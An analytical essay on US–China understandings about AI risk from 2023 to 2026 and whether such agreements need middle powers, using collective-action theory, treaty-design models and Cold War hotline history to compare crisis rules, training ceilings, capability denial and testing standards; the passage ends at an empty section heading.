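# Does a US–China agreement on AI need middle powers to work?

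## US–China agreements on AI, middle powers and what it means for an agreement to work

Companies in the United States and China build most of the most capable general-purpose AI models, but the risks of those models reach every other country too, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Since 2023 the two governments have talked about those risks on and off and reached a few understandings. Each is a two-power agreement, meaning that its only parties, at the start, are the two strongest states on the issue. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, India, the United Kingdom and France have no part in them. These countries are middle powers, which lack an AI industry on the American or Chinese scale but have enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to affect the outcome. Some analysts now want Washington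 and Beijing to attempt larger agreements, and it is an open question whether those could work without the middle powers as parties.

### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2023 the United States and China decided to hold formal talks on AI, and six months later their officials met in Geneva for the first official dialogue. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, judged the results modest in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a first agreed position when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told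 reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

That one sentence took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Russia was part of the difficulty even though it was not in the talks, because negotiating with Washington on AI and nuclear security risked opening a gap between Beijing and Moscow. If the negotiation did last that long, it began before the Geneva meeting, although a May 2026 newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, treats the statement as a product of that meeting.

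Formal talks on AI risk then stopped for two years, until President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 put them back on the agenda. A few days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, as Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, counted upcoming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. Accounts of a signed AI safety pact in May 2026 go too far, because Guo mentioned no signed text and Bessent was describing talks still to come.

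Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September produced more. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The seventh item on Beijing's own list of results matches the American wording in substance (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026), but Chinese officials kept the term "AI", even though the White House had announced that both sides would use the new one. The two militaries also agreed to conclude an unfinished memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

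The incident channel is the most practical item in the record but also the vaguest. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

The evidence for the newest understanding is weaker. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports the interview. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains only a general appeal by Xi for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and make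 sure that AI always stays under human control. It records no joint position on military AI. Bessent also changed his wording during the interview, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". The second wording probably would not cover a drone picking its target, which the first would.

None of the published wording limits what either country may build, provides for inspections or sets a penalty. Some observers approve of this. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practice and exclude export controls and open-source policy. After the September summit, Wang Zichen of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization saw value in the working-level mechanisms as a way to make stability between the two countries outlast their leaders' personal rapport.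 The Associated Press report that quoted him, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), carried by ABC News, also noted that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs.

### Four kinds of AI agreement

Nearly everything the two governments have agreed on so far is a crisis rule, meant to prevent an accidental conflict. These rules set up a hotline, require notice of incidents or require human control. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons could be used as a clause of this kind as it stands. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whose views appear in the May 2026 newsletter, says a channel for incidents might matter because one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.

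A training ceiling would go much further, by limiting how large or how capable a new model may be. Regulators usually measure the scale of training in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, defines a "frontier" model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, though the law attaches duties to such models and does not forbid them. A ceiling could use the same measure, with a number chosen here only for illustration: "Neither party shall permit anyone under its jurisdiction to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP." The United States and China have made no such agreement, although the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to discuss the pace of development in their September talks. According to ChinaTechNews'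 *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Capability denial instead aims to keep dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists, criminals and other states, and it need not slow the two powers themselves. In May 2026, Bessent described the aim of the talks as "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. A clause might oblige each government to stop its companies from publishing the weights of any model that can give serious help with making a biological weapon. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; whoever has them can run the model without its maker's permission.) Such a clause would affect open-source policy, which MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep out of the talks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has also warned against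 using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models.

The last kind is a testing standard, a shared method for measuring the risks of AI models. A modest clause would have the two governments compare their methods. Bessent announced before the Shenzhen meeting that they would share these methods, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A more demanding clause would read: "Each party shall run the agreed tests on every new frontier model before release and give the other party the results." The obstacle is deciding who defines the tests. Cai favours exchanging evaluation methods but doubts that China would accept a framework that the United States had defined alone.

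### Effectiveness and compliance

Scholars of international relations call arrangements like these regimes. The political scientist Stephen Krasner's definition, which became standard in the early 1980s, describes a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge in a given area, or more simply, what states have come to expect of each other on an issue. A regime can grow out of a treaty but does not need one. The Lima statement is not a treaty, but if American and Chinese officers came to rely on each other to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, that would be the beginning of a regime.

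An agreement's effectiveness is how far it reduces the problem it was made for, compared with what would have happened without it. This differs from compliance, which means that the parties do what they promised. Suppose that 100 units of some dangerous activity take place worldwide each year, 90 of them in the United States and China. The two governments agree to halve their share and do so, which removes 45 units. Customers, researchers and money then move abroad, and the activity in other countries grows from 10 units to 25. Both governments have complied fully, but the world total has fallen by only 30 units, a third less than the 45 they cut. Restricted activity that moves to other states, or grows there, because the parties restrain themselves is called leakage.

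Compliance and effectiveness can differ even without leakage. If the two governments had promised only to stay below 120 units, both could have complied without changing anything. If they had promised to halve their activity but cut it by only a third, both would be in breach, but 30 dangerous units would still have disappeared. The Lima statement may resemble the first promise. If neither government ever meant to hand nuclear decisions to a machine, complying requires no change, and any benefit has to come from reassurance.

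What it means for an agreement to work also depends on the kind of agreement. A crisis rule works if it makes an accidental war between the two powers less likely. A training ceiling works to the extent that it delays the first model above the limit, whoever trains it. Capability denial works to the extent that it keeps a determined group from getting the dangerous ability from any source, and a testing standard works to the extent that governments trust the results enough to act on them. Other countries barely affect whether a crisis rule works, but they account for most of the difficulty of capability denial.

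### Middle powers and the positions open to them

"Middle power" is a disputed term. Some scholars classify states by material and military capability, others by regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions or how their diplomats describe them. Schwab and colleagues found that writers on AI tend to use the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. They object that defining middle powers by wealth leaves out countries whose rules may matter a good deal. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

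Their own definition is based on a country's position in the AI economy. An AI middle power is a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate models when they are created, but whose market, regional influence or rules give it some leverage over how companies deploy them. To decide who hosts a frontier developer, they used California's legal definition and outside estimates of training compute, as of 30 July 2026. France and Canada were borderline cases because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models but fall below the threshold.

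This definition suits a study of domestic law, but it is a little too narrow for judging an international agreement because it mainly covers what countries can do once a model exists. The Netherlands and South Korea matter at least as much for their role in the chip industry, long before that stage. The broader definition, a state with enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to affect the outcome, covers both kinds of influence. It also groups very different countries together, so a finding about the Netherlands and chips may not hold for India or the United Kingdom.

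A middle power can be a party to a given agreement, a cooperating non-party or an outsider. A party has consented to the agreement and is bound by its terms. A cooperating non-party has not joined but helps under a side arrangement. Japan, for example, might match its export rules to a US–China agreement on capability denial in return for access to test results. An outsider does neither, but it need not be hostile, and many outsiders will not have been invited. A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it, so the United States and China cannot bind Japan or France by signing one between themselves. A country may also hold different positions on different subjects, such as being a party to a testing standard but an outsider to a crisis rule.

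### Conduct and membership

Asking whether a US–China agreement on AI "needs" middle powers raises two separate questions. The first is whether their conduct affects how much the agreement reduces the problem it addresses. The second is whether membership is the way to secure the conduct that the US and China want. Confusing the two can lead to the conclusion that a country must sign because it could do damage, or that it can safely be ignored because its signature isn't needed.

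At the September summit, Trump and Xi reached an understanding outside AI that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. The understanding is about Iran's conduct, but Iran is not a party to it, so the two powers would have to get their way by other means, such as pressure or inducement. The US has done something similar in the chip trade. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, as AsiaOne reported. Washington tried to control what happens in those data centres through its own export law, without bringing the host countries into any agreement.

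Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has proposed extending the Lima statement to other nuclear powers, including Russia, France and the United Kingdom. Whether those countries' conduct matters depends on which danger the agreement is meant to prevent. British and French practice makes little difference to the risk that an American or Chinese AI system starts a war between the United States and China. Sun's proposal looks necessary if the danger is an AI system launching a nuclear weapon anywhere, since that could happen in any nuclear-armed state.

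Chinese specialists differ in emphasis on who should take part. Cai opposes leaving AI governance to a few technologically advanced states and wants countries of the Global South to participate, an argument as much about who has the right to make rules as about results. A May 2026 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign-policy think tank in Beijing, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to bring the rest of the world to an effective framework. The two positions are compatible if the two powers begin and others join later, but they differ on who should draft the initial rules.

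Schwab and colleagues argue that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that bind the leading laboratories, but can build the institutions and procedures that support such treaties. This role is close to that of a cooperating non-party. Their data suggest that many of these institutions and procedures still lack legal force. Only 22 percent of the provisions they mapped are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the study outside the European Union legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. Almost all the evaluation bodies they found can examine a model but have no power to act on the result. A middle power that wanted to help enforce a US–China testing standard, as a party or from outside, would in most cases have to pass new domestic laws first.

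## How many states must take part in different kinds of common problem

A US–China agreement may or may not depend on what countries like Japan or France do, according to the kind of problem it addresses. Two governments can run a hotline by themselves, but they cannot eradicate a disease that survives in a third country. Economists treat these as problems of public goods, which are benefits that reach everyone, including people who contributed nothing. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe is a public good. If the United States and China reduce that risk, people in India become safer too, whatever the Indian government does.

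### What one large member will do alone

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a shared interest does not by itself lead a group to act on it, because each member would prefer that the others contribute instead. In a large group, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. Olson therefore expected such a group not to act on its shared interest unless someone coerced its members or rewarded them separately for contributing.

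A small group can do better, especially if one member has much more at stake than the rest. Olson's condition for that member to act alone is F > C/V, where F is the member's share of the benefit, C is the total cost of the good and V is its value to the whole group. Suppose a safety measure costs 30 and is worth 100 to all states combined. A state that receives 40 of the 100 will pay the full cost alone, because it still gains 10. If ten equal states receive 10 each, none of them will pay for it alone.

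Even a state willing to pay for shared safety usually provides too little, because it stops once another unit would cost more than its own share of the benefit, ignoring what that unit would be worth to everyone else. The smaller members add nothing because they already benefit from what the large one bought. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied the idea to NATO and the United Nations, with data showing that the larger members paid more than their proportional share.

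On many AI risks, the United States and China are in an intermediate position. Neither can remove the danger alone, but each has good reason to watch what the other does. Olson's book describes the outcome in such groups as indeterminate. His later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), is more optimistic about pairs. It argues that two large firms with equal stakes have a reason to keep bargaining until they reach the best joint outcome, and that this incentive weakens as the number of firms grows.

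The reasoning changes when an outsider can take what the members give up. If firms hold back output to raise prices, a firm outside the arrangement can expand and sell at the higher price until the others have no customers left. Olson concluded that such a group usually needs every firm in the market, which lets any holdout demand much of the gain in return for joining. A limit on AI training is partly like this. India can benefit from the added safety without reducing the benefit to Americans or Chinese, but customers who cannot buy a more capable model from an American company may buy one from a French company. Olson added that a group can survive a holdout whose costs rise steeply as it expands. This is probably true of frontier AI for now, since an outsider would need a very large number of scarce chips.

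### The smallest group that gains from restraint

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling considered players in identical positions who each choose between restraint and no restraint. Each player does better by not restraining itself, whatever the others do, but everyone gains when others show restraint. Schelling used k for the size of the smallest group whose members are better off if they all show restraint than if nobody does, even though everyone outside the group carries on as before.

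In the simplest version, each state that restrains itself provides a benefit b to every state, itself included, and pays a cost c. Because b is less than c, no state gains from restraint on its own. If k states restrain themselves, each of them ends up with k × b − c, so restraint pays the group once k × b exceeds c. With c = 4 and b = 1.5, the group needs three states:

| States restraining themselves | Net result for each of them | Result for each outsider |
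|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose instead that the two members are great powers, and that restraint by either gives every state a benefit of 3, while the power restraining itself still gives up 4. A great power acting alone would be worse off by 1, but if both act, each is better off by 2, so two are enough. Schelling's model assumes equal players, but he allowed for one of double weight, under certain conditions, by counting it as two. That gives the same answer here, since two great powers count as four ordinary states and the group needs only three.

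Reaching k makes an agreement worth having, but not stable. Either great power would get 3 by cheating while the other kept its promise, but only 2 by complying. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett explains why a pair may still manage to enforce its bargain, using pollution in the Great Lakes as his example. The United States and Canada can each promise to cut pollution only as long as the other does, and the threat to resume is believable because neither wants to cut alone. In a larger group, members who abandon their restraint to punish one defector may mostly hurt themselves. Other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for instance, after the United States declined to join.

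Two states may also be enough to make an agreement worthwhile, even when adding a third would improve it. Suppose a middle power's restraint benefits every state by 1.5, including itself, but the middle power gives up 4 by restraining itself. Joining would leave it 2.5 worse off, while the two great powers would gain a combined 3. They could compensate it in full and still be 0.5 better off than without it.

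The size of the smallest worthwhile group can also depend on how many outsiders there are. In one of Schelling's examples, a harbour becomes clogged when more than 40 vessels operate at once. With 100 shipowners, 90 can solve the problem by each operating a third of the time, so that 30 of their vessels are out at once, along with the 10 that did not join. With 120 owners, all of them must do the same to get down to 40. Whaling can be worse, because no group of whalers gains by holding back if enough outsiders hunt freely. Sharing the cost of a lighthouse is different, since extra ships that use the light without paying do not make it dimmer. A new AI developer outside a US–China agreement could therefore raise the number of members the agreement needs, or make restraint pointless, even if both countries kept their commitments.

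### How separate efforts combine

These calculations assume that each state's effort adds to a total. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that economists had long assumed this too, but other rules are possible. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the least active member provides. Under a best-shot rule, the largest single effort determines how much everyone gets.

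Barrett applied this classification to relations between states in a 2006 chapter and then in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). According to Anomaly's (2009) review of the book, his spectrum runs from problems that one country can solve to problems that need every country. Deflecting an asteroid requires only one capable country. Greenhouse gases are in the middle because emissions add up, and a small country like Monaco can stay out of a climate agreement without making much difference. Eradicating polio requires every country because the virus can spread again from the last place where it survives.

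Barrett's chapter also discusses coordination, in which states mainly need to do the same thing. Pilots and air traffic controllers need a common language, for example. Once others have adopted such a rule, a state usually gains by following it, so the rule needs little enforcement.

How much a two-power deal achieves can depend heavily on whether harm adds up across states or depends on the weakest link. Suppose that, of every 100 units of a risky activity, one power carries out 60, the other 25 and the rest of the world 15. Both powers agree to stop entirely, and none of their activity moves to other countries. If harm is proportional to activity, the deal removes 85 percent of it, but if a single unit anywhere is enough to cause the whole harm, the remaining 15 may leave the world as exposed as before.

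Many real problems fall between these cases. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats weakest-link and best-shot problems as the two ends of a range, with "weaker link" situations in between. How much the two-power deal helps depends on where a problem falls in that range. If each of the 100 units independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent, and the deal cuts it to about 14 percent. If each unit has a 50 percent chance, catastrophe is almost certain with or without the deal.

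One advantage of weakest-link problems is that a state cannot slack off and still enjoy the protection. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Similarly, the last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eradicate it, because it could then stop vaccinating. Barrett's chapter estimates that eradication was worth roughly 459 times the international money spent on it. Even so, the campaign nearly failed, partly because some poor countries could not afford their share of the work.

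That comparison is only partly reassuring for AI. Every government wanted to be rid of smallpox, but a government might hope to profit from AI models that the United States and China had agreed not to build. Its reason to cooperate could weaken just when its cooperation mattered most.

### Testing standards and capability denial

A testing standard is mostly a coordination problem. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) proposed that the US and China begin with how to test models for extreme risks, much as carmakers crash-test vehicles before selling them. Two states can start this exchange and benefit immediately. Each additional state that adopts the same methods makes results comparable in one more place, but the effort does not depend on reaching a particular number of participants.

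Almost any pair of states with the necessary expertise could start a shared standard. Sandia National Laboratories named the United Kingdom and Japan as partners for the United States if work with China proved impossible. Writing a good test is closer to a best-shot problem, since one capable institute can do it for everyone. The larger risk for a two-power standard is that other states adopt a different one. Barrett observed that Europe and North America ended up with different television standards, and that a poor standard can survive even when everyone would gain by changing it.

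All this assumes that governments use the tests to learn about models. If they also rely on the tests to keep dangerous models out of circulation, an untested model from a country outside the agreement could defeat that purpose, and the agreement becomes more like capability denial.

Capability denial is the closest of the four to a weakest-link problem, because a terrorist group needs only one source for a dangerous model. If a company anywhere publishes the weights, people everywhere can copy them. Closing 85 percent of the sources achieves little if the rest still offer an equally capable model. The United States and China can manage alone only while every model with the dangerous ability comes from their own companies, and even then a single release or theft is hard to undo.

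Physical obstacles make the problem less extreme. A group that wants a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and skill, so better controls in one country may block some attempts. However, many countries need to adopt those controls. Singer supports narrow talks between the two governments but wrote that they could not make AI safe on their own. For example, Singer wrote that better physical security at biological laboratories would have to be worldwide.

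### How a training ceiling changes over time

A training ceiling is harder to classify because its character changes as other countries catch up. The argument rests on four premises:

1. An outsider that is far behind cannot train a model above the ceiling, whatever its government decides.
2. The smaller models that it can train add to the world's risk roughly in proportion to their number and strength.
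3. Some outsider will eventually be able to train a model above the ceiling, and will choose to do so.
4. One model above the ceiling is enough to cause the harm that the ceiling is meant to prevent.

While outsiders are far behind, their activity is like the 15 units in the illustration of additive harm. Some risk remains, but the two powers can still remove most of the danger. Once an outsider can cross the ceiling and does so, restraint by everyone else no longer prevents the harm. Even if its text has not changed, the treaty then needs every state capable of breaking the limit to take part, rather than just two.

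Current conditions support the premise that outsiders cannot yet cross a high ceiling, since even France and Canada, the borderline cases in Schwab and colleagues' study, fell below the frontier threshold. Some outsider will probably catch up eventually, though estimates of how soon vary a good deal. It is less certain that this state would then cross the ceiling, since it might decide that the model is too dangerous or fear losing its access to chips.

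The most disputable premise is that one model is enough. It is plausible if the danger is a system that escapes human control or gives its owner a decisive military advantage. If the danger is instead a small chance of a serious accident with each new model, the number of models still matters after outsiders catch up, and the problem remains largely additive. But if one model is enough, the ceiling is a weakest-link problem between the United States and China from the first day, because either could defeat it alone. The additive description then applies only to the outsiders.

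A ceiling on AI models can delay the first model above it even if a capable outsider does not take part. Suppose that, without an agreement, companies would produce models above the ceiling at random times, averaging ten a year, 8.5 of them from the two powers. The first would arrive after about five weeks on average. If the two powers stopped, the average wait would be eight months. That delay might be valuable if governments and researchers used it to prepare, but it would not prevent the model from being built.

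### Crisis rules and a third nuclear power

A crisis rule seems to need only the two states whose conflict it is meant to prevent. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The United States and the Soviet Union were the only parties to the June 1963 memorandum that set up a direct teleprinter link between them, which became known as the hotline.

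The link proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the area. A third state's action had created a risk of misunderstanding between the superpowers, but they could deal with it through a channel only they shared. They still needed some practical help from other countries, because the main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki.

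The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 followed years of collisions and near misses between American and Soviet ships and aircraft. It required commanders to keep their distance, banned simulated attacks and required the two navies to review problems every year. Large American and Soviet fleets operated close together in the Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 without a serious clash. The rules probably helped, though both navies had other reasons to be careful.

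Both cases support the claim that two parties are enough, but only for the danger between those two. The 1972 agreement did not cover encounters between British and Soviet ships. Britain signed its own version with Moscow in 1986, and France, the Netherlands and Japan later did the same. A channel between two states also doesn't help if one of them ignores it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary, a problem that no middle power could have fixed by joining.

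Each additional nuclear state adds pairs of states that might go to war by accident. Two nuclear states form one pair, three form three, and the nine that now have nuclear weapons form 36. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing covers only one of those 36 pairs. It can still work well for that pair, but it does not protect against accidental nuclear war in general.

The third power can also make the original pair less safe by causing confusion about who did what. In 1967 the superpowers could quickly establish who had attacked the *Liberty*. If an AI system broke into the computers behind American missile warnings, officials might not know whether it came from China, Russia or a criminal group. Beijing could use the channel to deny responsibility, but Washington would have to decide whether to believe the denial. Information from Russia, or from an ally that had seen the same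 intrusion, could matter a great deal to that decision, even though neither country would need to be a party.

Third countries can undermine rules on human control more easily than they can undermine hotlines. A hotline to China does not weaken the United States against Russia, so the United States has little reason to give it up because of what Russia does. Russia could, however, put strain on a US promise to China to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, even without being party to it. If American commanders came to believe that Russia had automated its own forces and could strike faster as a result, they might press for automation too.

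## Small clubs and universal treaties: the trade-off between depth and membership

Even when other countries' conduct matters, inviting them to join could weaken the agreement that the United States and China would have reached alone. Many international relations scholars expect a trade-off between an agreement's depth, which is how much it changes what its parties would otherwise do, and its breadth, which is how many states it covers. An AI treaty that halved the size of the largest training runs in two countries would be deep and narrow, while a declaration by 190 governments that AI ought to be safe would be broad and shallow.

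Scholars call a regime with restricted membership a club, especially if it reserves some benefits for its members. A universal regime is open to all states and aims to include nearly all of them.

### The case for a small club

In 1992 the political scientist Miles Kahler described "minilateralism" as a "system of governance through great power collaboration". *A minilateral solution for global climate change?* (Falkner, 2015) treats this as the classic definition. A US–China agreement is the smallest possible version. Climate researchers have proposed similar groups, ranging from about twenty members to just the US and China.

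The main argument for clubs is that small groups can bargain more easily. Negotiators have fewer national interests to reconcile and fewer side deals to strike, and fewer governments can veto the result. They also have less reason to posture if they meet in private. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, two weeks of talks among all the parties failed to produce a treaty. A small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, then agreed on a short political statement, the Copenhagen Accord. Falkner points out, however, that they succeeded by avoiding the hardest question, how to divide the cuts in emissions.

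A small group should also find it easier to catch cheating. With only two members, each government has just one other to watch, and if the agreement is broken, a government that kept its own promise knows who broke it. But most climate clubs never set up a full system for checking what their members did, and major powers have usually resisted strict inspection in environmental agreements of any size.

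The argument about depth owes much to George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), by Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, quotes an example from their 1996 article, a plan to protect the Mediterranean. Governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful limits on dumping and leaving out enforcement, and pollution then increased. In 1998 Downs, Rocke and Barsoom predicted that agreements that start small and add members later would tend to become deeper than those that start with many.

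Supporters of clubs can still pursue universal treaties. Robert Keohane and David Victor have proposed building several clubs side by side as parts of a "regime complex", a loose set of institutions that deal with the same subject without a comprehensive treaty covering them all. Under this approach, a US–China hotline, a network of testing institutes and a wider treaty on dangerous models could all reduce AI risks even if their members differed.

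### What a wider membership adds

An agreement with more members leaves less room for leakage. In the earlier example, leakage cancelled a third of the two powers' cuts. This would not have happened if the other countries had joined and kept their activity at its original level. Climate clubs face a similar difficulty, because leaving out reluctant emitters makes a strong deal easier to reach but reduces its effect on world emissions.

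Additional members can also share the costs. If an inspection system costs 60 a year, splitting it equally among six members instead of two could cut each share from 30 to 10. Some of the six would probably prefer to let the others pay, as Olson's theory predicts, but even modest contributions would reduce what the two largest members pay.

The remaining argument is about legitimacy. Falkner distinguishes between the legitimacy an institution gains from good results and the legitimacy it gains from fair and inclusive procedures. A great-power club may produce good results and still look unfair. Developing countries have objected strongly to climate clubs because they fear losing their place in the negotiations. Cai Cuihong similarly wants the Global South to have a part in governing AI. A government that had no say in a rule may also be less willing to help enforce it.

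### Where the trade-off comes from

The trade-off looks almost inevitable in the model that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom published in 1998. Gilligan, in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), explains it with eleven states ordered by how much pollution each wants to allow, from state 1, the strictest, to state 11, the most permissive. Members choose a single limit by majority vote, so the middle member's preference wins. If all eleven join, they adopt the limit state 6 wants, but if only the five strictest join, they adopt the much tighter limit state 3 wants. The smaller treaty does not necessarily cut more pollution overall, because the other six states can pollute as they like.

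Gilligan traced the trade-off to the assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. That assumption has the odd consequence that states 1 and 2 in the five-state treaty could pollute more than before and still comply. Many real treaties don't require the same policy of every member. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, left the United States, Japan and Canada with different levels of pollution, and the Kyoto Protocol gave its members different targets.

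Suppose two states on a shared sea want clean water and a third does not much care. The two agree to strict limits on their own pollution. The third could then join with a looser limit, and all three would be better off as long as that limit was below its current emissions. The two strict states would have no reason to relax their own limits, because polluting more would not make the treaty more attractive to the third.

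In Gilligan's formal model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate pollution limit for each member. If any invited state refuses, nobody cuts pollution in that round and the bargaining continues, possibly with a new proposer. The proposer offers each of the others just enough to make it sign, or just enough to keep it from cheating if that takes more. When an additional state agrees to cut its pollution, the existing members gain more than they needed to sign, so the proposer can ask them for deeper cuts. Each of those cuts also benefits the other members, so the proposer can then ask for slightly more.

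Gilligan illustrated this with four ordinary states, which would each emit 1 unit if left alone, and a heavy polluter that would emit 2. The figures below are rounded.

| | No treaty | Treaty without the heavy polluter | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the three other ordinary states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Heavy polluter | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| World total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

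Adding the least cooperative state makes the treaty deeper for three of the four original members but slightly loosens the limit on the fourth, the proposer. Gilligan proved only that limits on members other than the proposer never loosen when a state joins, so the result is a little weaker than it first appears for a great power that writes the rules.

Another weakness is that the heavy polluter signs in the model only because its refusal would stop the other four from going ahead. It would prefer to stay out while they cut their emissions. A US–China agreement could take effect without India, so India would have less reason to accept a limit unless it received something in return.

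The argument has some historical support. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 percent of the world's market economies. Fear of weaker rules did not lead its founders to exclude protectionist countries. The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of the chemicals it restricted. But the trade-off appeared in Europe's monetary union, where members had to share a single money supply. Governments discussed letting a "hard core" of countries go first, and they set strict economic conditions for joining.

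### When a leading state prefers a small group

*Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) derives a trade-off between depth and membership from a model without voting. The largest state chooses the members of a coalition and demands the same effort from each. Larger states add more with that effort, because a state of size w that makes effort a adds w × a<sup>b</sup> to the public good, at a cost to itself of a<sup>c</sup>. Here b is between 0 and 1 and c is greater than 1, so each extra unit of effort adds less and costs more than the one before. The game repeats indefinitely, and if a member fails to contribute, everyone stops contributing for several periods and then resumes.

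A given effort is as much of a burden for a small state as for a large one, but the small state's effort adds much less to the public good. A small state also has more to gain than a large one by cheating for one period and accepting the punishment. When the leader demands more effort, the burden of contributing grows faster than the benefit, and the smallest states drop out first.

The leader's threat is also believable only if the leader would rather pause the whole project than carry on without the cheater. This is hard for a very large leader, because it would mostly lose its own contribution by pausing, and a small cheater hardly matters to it. Larger leaders therefore tend to have smaller coalitions that do more.

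Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of worlds, holding the combined size of the other states at 2 and raising the leader's size from 0.65 to 1. In worlds with many small states, the average effort the leader demanded rose from 1.80 to 2.86, while the combined size of the states that joined it fell from 0.88 to 0.64. In worlds with fewer, more evenly sized states, the average effort demanded rose from 5.04 to 7.40, while the combined size of the states that joined fell only from 1.25 to 1.09. Coalitions were broader and deeper in these worlds than in those with many small states, because the leader did not have to accommodate very small members.

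Even in this model, the trade-off does not always hold. In one worked example, the most the leader could usefully demand rose from 10.45 with two partners to 14.88 with all five. Institutions can also improve both depth and breadth by detecting cheating sooner, which leaves less time to profit from it. A leader that can shut non-contributors out of the benefits without losing too much itself avoids the problem altogether.

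Stone and colleagues accept that a separate quota for each country would bring every state in, but they consider this unrealistic because governments nearly always set contributions by a general rule and haggling over individual quotas is slow. Gilligan cites the Kyoto Protocol's targets as proof that duties can vary, while Stone and colleagues stress that negotiators argued about general rules to justify those targets, and that the process was inefficient. Writing separate terms seems manageable for six or ten middle powers, but probably not for 190 countries.

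The model also has a single leader, but the United States and China would first have to agree on what to ask of everyone else, and each might want easier terms for its own friends.

### Which treaty terms attract members

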